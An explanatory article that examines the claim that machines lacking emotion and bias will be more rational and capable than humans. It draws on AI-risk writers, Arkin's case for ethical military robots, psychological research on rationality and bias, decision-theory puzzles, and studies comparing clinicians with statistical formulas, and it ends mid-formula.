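# Are Machines More Rational Than Humans, and Does Freedom from Emotion and Bias Make AI More Capable?

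## The argument that unbiased machines will outperform people

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that machines will make better decisions than people because machines lack emotions and the mental habits that lead people into predictable mistakes. People tire, take offence, believe what suits them and answer the same question differently on different days. A machine that did none of this, but otherwise matched a person's knowledge and ability, ought to beat the person at nearly everything. Versions of this argument go back at least to the early 2000s and appear in papers on the future of AI, in economics and in the debate over military robots. Judging them requires the technical meanings of "rational", "biased" and "capable", which people often confuse in everyday speech.

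### What "rational" means

Researchers who study human judgment distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Epistemic rationality* means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and its usual standard is probability theory. *Instrumental rationality* means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, whatever they are, and its usual standard is expected utility theory. Luke Muehlhauser, who in the early 2010s ran the Singularity Institute, a research group focused on the risks of advanced AI, sets out this distinction in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. He treats these standards as laws that people often break. In his view, breaking the laws of probability makes people less likely to form true beliefs, and breaking the laws of decision theory makes them less likely to get what they want.

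For beliefs, the central law is Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once one has seen evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts, 20 of them cracked, and a scanner flags 95% of the cracked parts and 10% of the sound ones. The scanner then flags 19 of the 20 cracked parts and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so the probability that a flagged part is cracked is 19/117, or about 16%. Someone who puts the probability at 95% has looked at the scanner's hit rate and forgotten how rare cracks are, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

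For actions, the thing to compare is *expected utility*: the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

EU(option) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Suppose a traveller values arriving on time at 100 and arriving late at 20. The eight o'clock train is punctual with probability 0.7, so it is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. The seven o'clock train is punctual with probability 0.95, but taking it means losing an hour's sleep, which lowers the value of either outcome by 10, so it is worth 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86. She should take the earlier train. If she hardly minded being late and valued a late arrival at 80, the eight o'clock would be worth 94 and the seven o'clock 89, and she should take the later train. The calculation ranks the trains using her values but does not supply those values, which matters when the argument turns to emotion.

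A *cognitive bias* is a systematic error, measured against a stated standard, while *noise* is random scatter in judgments of the same case. An insurance adjuster who values every damaged car 10% too high is biased, while one whose estimate for the same car changes from day to day is noisy. Muehlhauser defines bias more narrowly, as a particular way of violating logic, probability theory or decision theory. If a bias is by definition a departure from the laws of rationality, it is almost trivial that an agent with fewer biases is more rational, and the real dispute is whether a given human habit is a bias.

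*Capability* is measured success at tasks, whatever the process behind it. A chess program that beats every human player is more capable at chess, whether or not anyone would call it rational. The AI systems that most people now use are *language models*, which developers train to predict text and then usually tune with human feedback. The writers who shaped the argument worked before such models were widely used, and mostly pictured minds that engineers would design piece by piece.

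### The argument in its sources

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives the most systematic version of this argument. He asks what might give a "digital mind" an advantage over a human one. A digital mind could be an upload (a software copy of a human mind) or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose psychology may have little in common with a human's. Much of his answer concerns faster hardware, self-improvement and co-operation between copies. The rest covers "human handicaps", the ways in which human reasoning goes wrong. Sotala thinks these handicaps do enormous harm, through bad investments, wrongful imprisonment and scams that can crash a national economy. A mind without them would reason more reliably than people do, and might also exploit people who have them.

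Some of the handicaps are shortcuts, such as answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to go by how fast it has grown so far and overlook whatever might stop it. The shortcut often works. Sotala treats such habits as assumptions that fail in a modern environment, or as the best a brain with limited computing resources can do, and he expects that a digital mind could rewrite them. He cites a 1998 finding by Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it all along). He takes this as evidence that limited resources are part of the cause. Because the finding is a correlation among humans, it supports a claim about the benefits of computing power more than one about the benefits of being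 a machine.

Other handicaps come from human evolution. People read human motives into nonhuman minds, even when experimenters tell them not to, and Sotala expects this to hurt anyone who tries to predict an AI. He grants that an AGI may also have trouble predicting people, since it may start without an efficient model of how they behave. He also draws on a theory from evolutionary psychology that people acquire beliefs that help them socially, whether or not the beliefs are true, such as a confidence in their own success that helps to win allies. On this theory, much reasoning may only find respectable grounds for a first emotional reaction. His boldest claim is that, if such socially motivated cognition distorts human thinking strongly enough, a mind without the distortion could be "immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories".

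Sotala adds boredom, procrastination, mental fatigue and burnout. The operators of an upload could copy it while it was rested and swap in the fresh copy when it tired, and engineers might never need to build boredom into an AGI. A decade earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) noted in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that computer programs do repetitive work without boredom and long tasks without mistakes caused by distraction or an overfull short-term memory. He also expected non-human minds to be free of "evolutionary misoptimizations", traits that helped our ancestors to reproduce but now work against what people say they want, such as a preference for chocolate over lettuce.

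*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists "improved rationality" among the advantages of AI and contrasts real people with *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes the field of AI as an attempt to build a synthetic *Homo economicus*, though it calls the original mythical. An interview with David Parkes from Harvard's engineering school makes the claim more bluntly: people may not always make rational decisions, "but well-conceived algorithms do". This presents a design goal as a description of existing algorithms, and its truth depends entirely on what counts as "well-conceived".

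The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument to war in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), where he expects that armed robots will one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Two of his six reasons concern the soldier's state of mind. Engineers can design robots without the emotions that cloud judgment in combat, especially fear and anger. Robots also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to distort new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin mentions it as a suspected factor in the downing of an Iranian airliner by the warship USS Vincennes in 1988. His other reasons have less to do with emotion or bias. Robots need not protect themselves, may carry better sensors, can combine information from more sources faster, and might report misconduct by the soldiers beside them.

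Arkin bases the human half of the comparison on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to do so as those without. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These are self-reports, and heavy combat could cause both the anger and the abuse, so the survey cannot show how much of the abuse would stop if the anger were removed. Arkin also has no measurements of robots to compare with the survey.

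Arkin's list of reasons civilians die in war also includes motives that have little to do with emotion. Some combatants kill civilians because it serves their strategy, or because their side is weaker and sees no other way to fight. An agent without anger that cared only about winning could decide to do the same. The legal constraints that Arkin wants engineers to build into his robots are what would stop them.

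### Four premises

Without its examples, the argument comes down to four premises.

| Premise | Sections that bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Bias, noise and emotion hold people back. | Random error in human and machine judgment; When bias improves judgment; What emotion does in human decisions |
| 2. Machines lack bias, noise and emotion. | Random error in human and machine judgment; Human biases in language models; Emotion-like states in AI systems |
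| 3. Lacking them makes an agent more rational. | Whether rationality is a single ability; When bias improves judgment; What emotion does in human decisions |
| 4. A more rational agent is more capable across the board. | Whether more capable AI is more consistent; Where superhuman performance comes from |

Few people defend all four. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's case for algorithms, for instance, relies heavily on noise, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to become rational whatever state they start in.

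Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that unbiased machines will outperform people when other things are equal. A thermostat has no temper and is never overconfident, but it lacks the knowledge and skill to run a hospital. The machine must match the person in knowledge and skill, and it must not replace human errors with errors of its own.

Removing an error can make results worse if that error was offsetting another. Imagine a project manager who underestimates every job by 20% and then, out of anxiety, adds a quarter to the figure. Her schedules come out exactly right (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If a therapist cures her anxiety but not her optimism, every project will run late. The gain from removing a single bias or emotion therefore depends on the person's other tendencies, and anyone who argues from a list of human failings has to consider how those failings interact.

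### What its defenders concede

Proponents of the argument attach conditions to it, some of them major. Sotala assumes that minds are easy to understand and modify. He lists overcoming biases among the advantages that depend on this assumption, and says they become less pronounced to the degree that it is false. Language models fit the assumption poorly because their developers do not write the reasoning as code that someone could later correct. It emerges from training, largely on text that humans wrote. Sotala also suggests that an AGI might never have the biases in the first place, but for a language model this depends on whether it acquires human biases from human text.

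Sotala also sees a danger in letting a mind edit its own motives, because it may make itself feel that it is achieving its goals when it is not. His example is an upload that escapes the stress of its friends' deaths by deluding itself that they are still alive.

Yudkowsky warned that the advantages of computer programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". He argued that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell, so its character cannot be inferred from its hardware. He also cautioned against removing apparent quirks of the human design. Brain tissue that seems to exist only for recognising faces may also help people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so an engineer who left it out would lose more than expected. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky later remarked that he had thought the 2002 paper was about AI when its subject was really human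 intelligence.

The concessions about emotion go further. Muehlhauser's chapter *Why Spock is Not Rational* rejects the unemotional Mr Spock of *Star Trek* as a model of reason. Muehlhauser agrees that emotions often spoil decisions; anxious people, for example, overestimate risks. But he denies that a rational person should try to destroy emotions, since they create many of our goals and sometimes help us reach them. The traveller choosing between trains has to care about sleep or punctuality before she can calculate which train is better, because the arithmetic doesn't make either worth having.

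Arkin has put a version of an emotion into his own military software. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he describes a component called the ethical adaptor, which uses a mathematical model of guilt. After unexpectedly high battle damage, it changes the robot's behaviour to make a repeat less likely, and Arkin reports simulations of it at work. The robot doesn't have to feel anything for this to work. Still, the laboratory that argues for robots without fear and anger found a use for something that does part of the job of guilt. In an earlier chapter on emotion in robots, Arkin quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, for whom the open question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions.

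Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war, and he says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed. He lists several "daunting problems", including developing software that can distinguish combatants from civilians better than people can. Without that ability, a robot would benefit little from its lack of emotion.

The inference from "more rational" to "more capable across the board" has the least support in these sources. In an assessment of Sotala's paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher calls the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over humans the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". This thesis underlies the predictions that AI systems will design ever better successors in a runaway loop and that an AI with hostile goals would be catastrophic. Danaher finds that the advantages in hardware, self-improvement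 and co-operation make a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but are not enough, because a defender must also show that they are the kind of advantage that leads to either outcome. He does not assess the advantages of avoiding human bias.

Sotala's later paper on the subject, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, examines how AI could improve on mental simulation and pattern recognition, two of the main ingredients of human expertise. He concludes that AI could still go substantially beyond people, despite real limits on how far anyone can predict the world. A mind has to acquire both skills, and removing a bias does not provide them.

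## Whether rationality is a single ability

The claim that a machine without bias, noise and emotion would be more rational treats rationality as a single quantity that increases as errors are removed. Psychologists already use one such quantity, general intelligence. More than a century ago, Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests correlate, so people with large vocabularies also tend to do well at shape puzzles. He attributed this to a common factor, *g*. If rationality worked the same way, people who avoid one bias would tend to avoid the others, and an engineer who removed a few biases from a machine could take that as a sign of wider progress.

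### How errors on different tasks correlate

Stanovich and West, whose work on intelligence and bias Sotala cites, first considered whether people fail reasoning tasks only because of momentary lapses in concentration. Such lapses would be random, so a person's mistakes on one task would not predict her mistakes on another. To test this, they gave university students a set of tasks in the late 1990s. One task showed four cards, marked A, D, 3 and 7, and asked which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". (The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule.) Another used arguments such as "all mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. A third presented a friend's heartfelt advice about a car and a conflicting survey of many owners.

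Scores on different tasks correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the mistakes were not just lapses. Scores also correlated with academic ability. Among about 180 students, four of the tasks correlated with scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at between 0.35 and 0.47. Among about 530 others, a total score over seven tasks correlated with the SAT at 0.55, so the two share about 30% of their variation (0.55 squared). Single tasks correlated less strongly with the SAT. For outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, the correlation was only 0.17. The correlation for overconfidence was negligible, which weakens the support that Sotala drew from this work.

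The picture changed when they looked at more biases. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many of the best-known biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. Among them were

- anchoring, where a number that someone has just seen pulls her estimate towards it;
- framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options come in different words;
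- the sunk-cost effect, where people carry on with something because of what they have already spent on it;
- myside bias, where people weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe.

In another experiment, higher ability did help people avoid some errors. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because nine is more than one.

The design of the experiments is part of the explanation. In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), Stanovich and West say that the classic effects are largely independent of intelligence in "between-subjects" designs, where each participant sees only one version of a question. Half of them might read that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients, and the other half that 400 of the 600 will die, so nobody can notice that both versions describe the same treatment. People also get no cue that they are showing myside bias.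 Stanovich and West found this bias on 15 public policy questions in one large group of students, and the more able half showed no less of it on any question.

The biases are also only loosely related. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, tested 243 undergraduates on seven of them: anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, hindsight bias, base rate neglect, outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect. The correlations between biases were below 0.20. Unreliable tests can produce low correlations, but all the tests except the one for hindsight bias gave consistent results for the same person. Teovanović and colleagues concluded that a one-factor model of rational behaviour "is not plausible". However, undergraduates differ less in ability than the general population, which makes correlations look smaller.

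Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested a wider sample of 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and Atlanta. They gave each person four rationality tests and ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and used a statistical model to estimate what each group of tests had in common. Three of the rationality tests did share a common factor. It accounted for 74% of the variation in a test of the conjunction fallacy (rating "a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "a bank teller"), 33% in a test of base rates against stereotypes, and only 11% in the card task. The factor correlated with general intelligence at 0.54. A model that treated the two as the same ability, by fixing this correlation at 1, fitted the data significantly worse.

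On the fourth test, people who did better on the others gave answers further from the correct one. The test asked for the probability that a patient has a disease given a positive result, much like the problem about cracked parts in the factory. Rescoring it in other ways did not help. Burgoyne and colleagues admit that this result could count against a single underlying ability, and they left the test out of the model. Their common factor therefore covers only the tests on which the same people tended to do well, and it mostly reflects skill with probabilities.

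Other work suggests what the common part consists of. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, ran two studies and found a weak rationality factor, mostly explained by numeracy and "actively open-minded thinking", a willingness to look for reasons that one might be wrong. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that this very short test predicted performance on bias tasks better than measures of cognitive ability did. Its best-known question concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the question mostly measures whether someone bothers to check their first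 answer.

### A test of rational thinking

Stanovich and West had long argued that intelligence tests leave out rational thinking, and with Maggie Toplak they developed a way to measure it. Their book *The Rationality Quotient* (2016) presents the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. Some subtests contain problems in probability, in scientific reasoning or in resisting an obvious wrong answer. Others measure financial knowledge, or belief in astrology and conspiracy theories. The psychologists class such beliefs as "contaminated mindware", meaning acquired ideas that interfere with thinking.

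Stanovich and West argued in 2014 that a test of rationality needs many subtests because rational thinking draws on too many different habits and pieces of knowledge for one kind of puzzle to measure, even though one kind can measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fairly well. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient* (2017), a reader's notes on the book, gives an example. Teaching someone Bayes's rule should not be expected to make her more patient when she chooses between money now and more money later, so anyone who wants to improve rationality has to test the skills separately.

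The full CART correlated at 0.695 with a composite of verbal tests, which corresponds to about 48% of the variation. In a review for the journal *Intelligence*, Stuart Ritchie (2017) argues that this overlap undoes the book's main claim, that intelligence tests miss rationality, and that better measures of both would probably raise the correlation. He also objects that the book does not examine whether the CART predicts anything in life that an intelligence test fails to predict. Without such evidence, the CART may be only a new name for what intelligence tests already measure. Ritchie still accepts that the overlap is incomplete and that there is room for clever people to do stupid things.

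Another result in the book supports a general ability. According to Scattered Thoughts, a short test made only from the probability and scientific reasoning questions correlated at 0.79 with the rest of the CART, which is high for skills that are supposed to be independent. This can be reconciled with the studies of single biases, because most CART questions are obviously tests. A person who remembers her statistics course will use it when a question looks like an exam question, but she may not use it when a salesman quotes her a price. The blogger also complains that the CART measures what people can do at their best, while its developers want to know what people typically do.

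Stanovich told Hale (2016) that the book's goal was "a demonstration of concept", and that more steps remained before anyone could use the CART as a standardised test. The evidence so far suggests that people have a fairly general ability to solve problems with a recognisable right answer, and that this ability overlaps heavily with intelligence. There is little reason to think that it also protects them against myside bias or sunk costs.

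### Coherence and accuracy

Even beliefs alone can be judged by two standards. An agent's beliefs are *coherent* if they agree with one another and *accurate* if they agree with what happens, so a person can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about nearly everything.

Suppose it rains on 8 days out of 10, and two forecasters each repeat one forecast every day. Forecaster A gives rain a probability of 0.2 and dry weather 0.8, which add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. Forecaster B gives rain 0.75 and dry weather 0.35, which add up to 1.1 and so break those laws. A forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between its two probabilities and the truth (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

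| Forecast (rain, dry) | Error on a rainy day | Error on a dry day | Average over 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.20, 0.80 | 1.280 | 0.080 | 1.040 |
| B: 0.75, 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 | 0.345 |
| B made coherent: 0.70, 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.340 |

B is three times as accurate as A, even though B's forecasts violate the probability laws every morning. Making B coherent, by subtracting half of the 0.1 surplus from each number, cuts B's average error by only 0.005. The best constant forecast (0.8 and 0.2) has an average error of 0.320, so coherence removes a fifth of B's avoidable error and none of A's. A is inaccurate because A thinks it rarely rains, a mistake that A could find by looking at the rain records but not by checking one probability against the other.

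Still, making B's forecast coherent reduced its error by the same 0.005 on rainy days and dry ones. This follows from geometry. Each forecast can be plotted as a point, with the probability of rain along one axis and of dry weather along the other. All coherent forecasts lie on the straight line where the two add up to 1, and so do both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest move from B's point to this line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the old squared distance to the truth equals the new squared distance plus the square of the move. The improvement is therefore (0.75 + 0.35 − 1)² / 2 = 0.005, whether it rains or not. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this result, which is one of the best arguments for treating the laws of probability as a standard for belief.

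The guarantee applies only to a repair that moves the forecast to the nearest coherent point. If B had instead kept dry weather at 0.35 and cut rain to 0.65, B would have been coherent but less accurate, with an average error of 0.365. Someone who knew nothing about the local climate could not have known that the rain forecast was the wrong number to cut. So a machine that never contradicts itself has an advantage over an otherwise identical one that does, but that advantage may be small compared with the effect of knowing more.

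### Disputes over the standard

Stanovich, West and Toplak left some problems whose correct answers were still disputed out of their test. Such disputes extend to expected utility theory itself. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that many people make in a way that violates the theory. In the version below, one ticket is drawn at random from 100.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
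|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| S | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose P over Q because they would hate to lose a certain million. They choose S over R because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for five million. But tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in P as in Q, and the same in R as in S. If one ignores those tickets, the two choices are identical. Expected utility theory depends on the *independence axiom*, the rule that one should ignore them. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring P means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring S means the reverse. No utilities for the two prizes can make both true.

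The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory, reported that he had chosen P and S himself when he first saw the problem. After he had laid the options out by ticket, he decided that he had made a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that he need not have. On her account, an agent's values and probabilities leave something open, namely how much weight to give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. She represents this with a function r that the agent applies to probabilities. One starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much:

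value = u(worst) + r(probability of at least the next outcome) × (gain in utility) + ...

Suppose a cautious person has r(p) = p² and values a million at 1 and five million at 2. P is worth 1 to her and Q is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990, so she prefers P. R is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.012 and S is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.020, so she prefers S. Her choices fit one consistent set of attitudes, and on Buchak's view she is taking sensible means to her ends. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, under which she should take Q and S. Critics reply that someone who breaks the independence axiom can be led through a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. Defenders answer that she can plan ahead and stick to her plan.

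Some psychologists have looked to evidence about people to help decide which standard of rationality is right. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suggested in 1974 that the better people understand a genuine principle of rationality, the more readily they should accept it. When they showed participants the arguments on both sides of the Allais problem, most did not move towards the independence axiom, and participants found Allais's case at least as convincing as Savage's. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Stanovich and West (1999) extended the idea by asking whether more reflective and more able people follow a given standard more often than others do.

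The method has limits. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) reports two experiments with over 900 people. Those who took account of false alarms (how often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is false) scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, but those who treated base rates as relevant did not. Bayes's rule is a theorem, though, and most of the parts that the factory's scanner flags will be sound regardless of what people with high scores think about base rates. A result like this may show that people read a question differently from the experimenter, but it cannot show that the rule is wrong. Such results could do more to undermine the independence axiom, because the case for accepting it rests mainly on how reasonable it seems. The 2008 list of biases that do not correlate with ability includes "certainty effects" of the Allais kind, and if Buchak is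 right, some of these are not biases at all.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides people who agree about both the goal and the probabilities. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one. He has put $1 million in the closed box only if he predicted that you would take it alone. You may take the closed box or both. The predictor has already made his prediction and left.

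*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act causes. The closed box already contains the $1,000,000 with some probability q that the choice cannot affect. The closed box is therefore worth $1,000,000 × q and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so this theory recommends taking both.

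People who take one box point out that they end up rich. People who take both reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that nobody standing in front of the boxes can gain by leaving $1,000 behind. They also raise cases where an act would be good news but would change nothing. If a gene caused both heart disease and a love of chess, giving up chess would not protect anyone's heart. Some evidential theorists answer that a person who already notices her own love of chess learns nothing more about her genes by playing. Such predictors seem less far-fetched for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it beforehand to see what it will do. Removing every known bias from a machine would not settle how many boxes it should take.

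### Goals and baselines

Suppose the standard is agreed. To call a particular choice a mistake, one still has to know what the chooser wants. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put this as a formula. Let X stand for a person's circumstances and preferences, D(X) for what she actually chooses, and D*(X) for what she would choose if she had all the information she could feasibly get, understood the situation and thought it through. Her error is the difference:

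ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Different policies rest on different assumptions about this term. An economist who thinks people should be left alone assumes it is close to zero. One who enrols every worker in a pension plan unless they opt out assumes that nearly everybody errs in the same direction, by saving too little. In one survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more, which gives this second assumption some support. But a worker who is about to be evicted, or who is putting off a medical procedure because of its cost, may need to save less. An observer who sees only the savings rate cannot tell this worker from a careless one. In one well-known scheme, 28% of the workers who met individually with an adviser raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to wait for their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. Any of these choices could have been right for the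 worker who made it.

Changing the situation sometimes reveals the error. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for minor offences failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the date and place near the top, the rate fell by 7 percentage points, so at least those people had not weighed the penalty and decided to miss court. Ludwig and colleagues propose a general check, which is to give a random sample of people more information and advice and see who changes their mind. People who are already choosing as they would on reflection should change less. The check can find confusion, but not errors that the extra information fails to expose.

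How rational people seem also depends on what they are compared with. The online essay *Humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* argues that they are both. Walking to a door takes at least twenty correct steps in a row. Even if each step were a choice between only two options, someone acting at random would get them all right about once in a million attempts, yet people do this all day. Humans therefore control events with extraordinary precision compared with random behaviour, but hardly do better than chance compared with an agent of unlimited reasoning power, which could work out cures for several diseases from physics and some published articles.

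Suppose random behaviour scores 0 on some scale of success, a certain woman scores 60, and an unbounded optimiser scores a million. If full rationality means matching the optimiser, she is 0.006% of the way there. If it means doing the best anyone could with her brain and her time, and that best is 80, the same performance puts her 75% of the way. The essay extends the point to AI, since any real system has limited computing resources and its own shortcuts, and therefore its own biases. "More rational than a human" can mean closer to the unbounded optimiser or better at using the resources available, and a machine with a thousand times the computing power might well meet only one of these standards.

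### What might differ in machines

Weak correlations between rationality skills in people do not show whether rationality is a single ability in machines. A correlation describes how individuals differ, and people learn these skills separately. One person learns statistics at university, another learns from her parents to be patient with money, and neither lesson does much for the other skill. A program could instead store explicit probabilities and utilities and calculate the expected utility of its options before every act. It would ignore sunk costs, framing and vivid anecdotes for the same reason, which is that none of them enters the formula. If several such programs differed only in how much computation they could use, the ones that did better on one task would probably do better on most. Rationality in these programs would be close to a single ability, and it would make sense to try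 to improve it as a whole.

Somebody would still have to supply the program's values, its attitude to risk and its answer to Newcomb's problem, and if it used forecaster A's probabilities it would go out every day without an umbrella. Unlike such a program, a language model is shaped as a whole by training, so an improvement might spread to many skills. But the model might equally learn Bayes's rule from textbooks and the sunk-cost effect from other writing. Only tests can show which has happened. They must separate questions with a correct answer in probability or statistics from questions about what one would choose, because a choice can be called an error only once its purpose has been stated.

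## Random error in human and machine judgment

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure how far each judgment falls from it and divide the error into parts. This helps explain why simple formulas often predict better than experts who know far more than the formulas use, a result that surprised psychologists in the 1950s. Part of the reason is that people, unlike formulas, do not always give the same answer to the same case.

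### The parts of an error

Suppose a surveyor estimates how many days building repairs will take. Her estimates are on average 3 days longer than the best estimate anyone could make beforehand, which is her bias. Her errors also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 days, because she is more careful on some days than on others. This variation is her noise. Even the best estimate will be too long or too short, because nobody can foresee events such as a burst pipe.

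Her error on any job is her bias, plus that day's noise, minus the surprise in the job itself. To score her, statisticians square each error and take the average, which gives the *mean squared error*. Multiplying out the square also produces products of different parts, but these average to zero, because noise and surprises each average to zero and have nothing to do with each other. What remains is

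mean squared error = bias² + variance of the noise + variance of what no one could predict

A variance is a standard deviation squared. The last term is the same for every judge, so it doesn't affect comparisons between judges. The surveyor's own contribution is 3² + 4² = 9 + 16 = 25. Her noise accounts for 16 of this and her bias for 9, so her noise adds more error than her bias does. Her firm could send four surveyors with the same bias and amount of noise and average their estimates. If their random errors are independent, averaging divides the noise variance by four and leaves 9 + 4 = 13. The bias remains because all four share it.

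Noise does harm even when high and low estimates cancel over a year, because a client whose repairs overrun by a week gains nothing from another client's early finish. The formula counts both errors.

If a rule that looks only at the damaged floor area has a bias of 4 days and no noise, its error is 16. That is lower than the surveyor's 25, even though the rule's bias is larger. But consistency alone isn't enough, since a rule that answers "ten days" for every building is also perfectly consistent. The rule also has to use information relevant to the answer.

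### Experts against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising clinician, published a short book collecting the 22 studies he could find that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical models. Researchers had expected any experienced clinician to outperform the models. The economist Colin Camerer (2019) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* that the model beat or tied with the average clinician in every study.

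Later reviews covered many more studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 and concluded that formal methods were almost always at least as accurate as human judgment. The meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as well as human judgment in most of the others. Formal methods are also cheaper to use.

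Camerer describes a common explanation, that clinicians are good at measuring things and suggesting which ones matter, but less good at combining them. Meehl compared this to a supermarket checkout, where nobody guesses the total by looking at the groceries, because everyone knows the brain is bad at adding up.

A formula needs data, however, and often nobody has recorded the outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates the callers but rarely learns what happened to them. A statistician can still fit a formula to her ratings. The formula shows how much weight she usually gives each fact about a caller. It reflects her opinions but not the effects of her tiredness, boredom or distractions.

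Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. They had used 11 scores from a standard personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients already had clear diagnoses, so he could check the ratings. For 25 of the psychologists, the formula fitted to their ratings predicted the diagnoses better than the ratings themselves did. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

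| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to the typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Simple formula based on past diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best possible weighted sum of the scores | 0.46 |

The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is real but small, and Goldberg's algebra shows why. Replacing a clinician with her own formula changes the correlation by

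G × R × (1 − S) − C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

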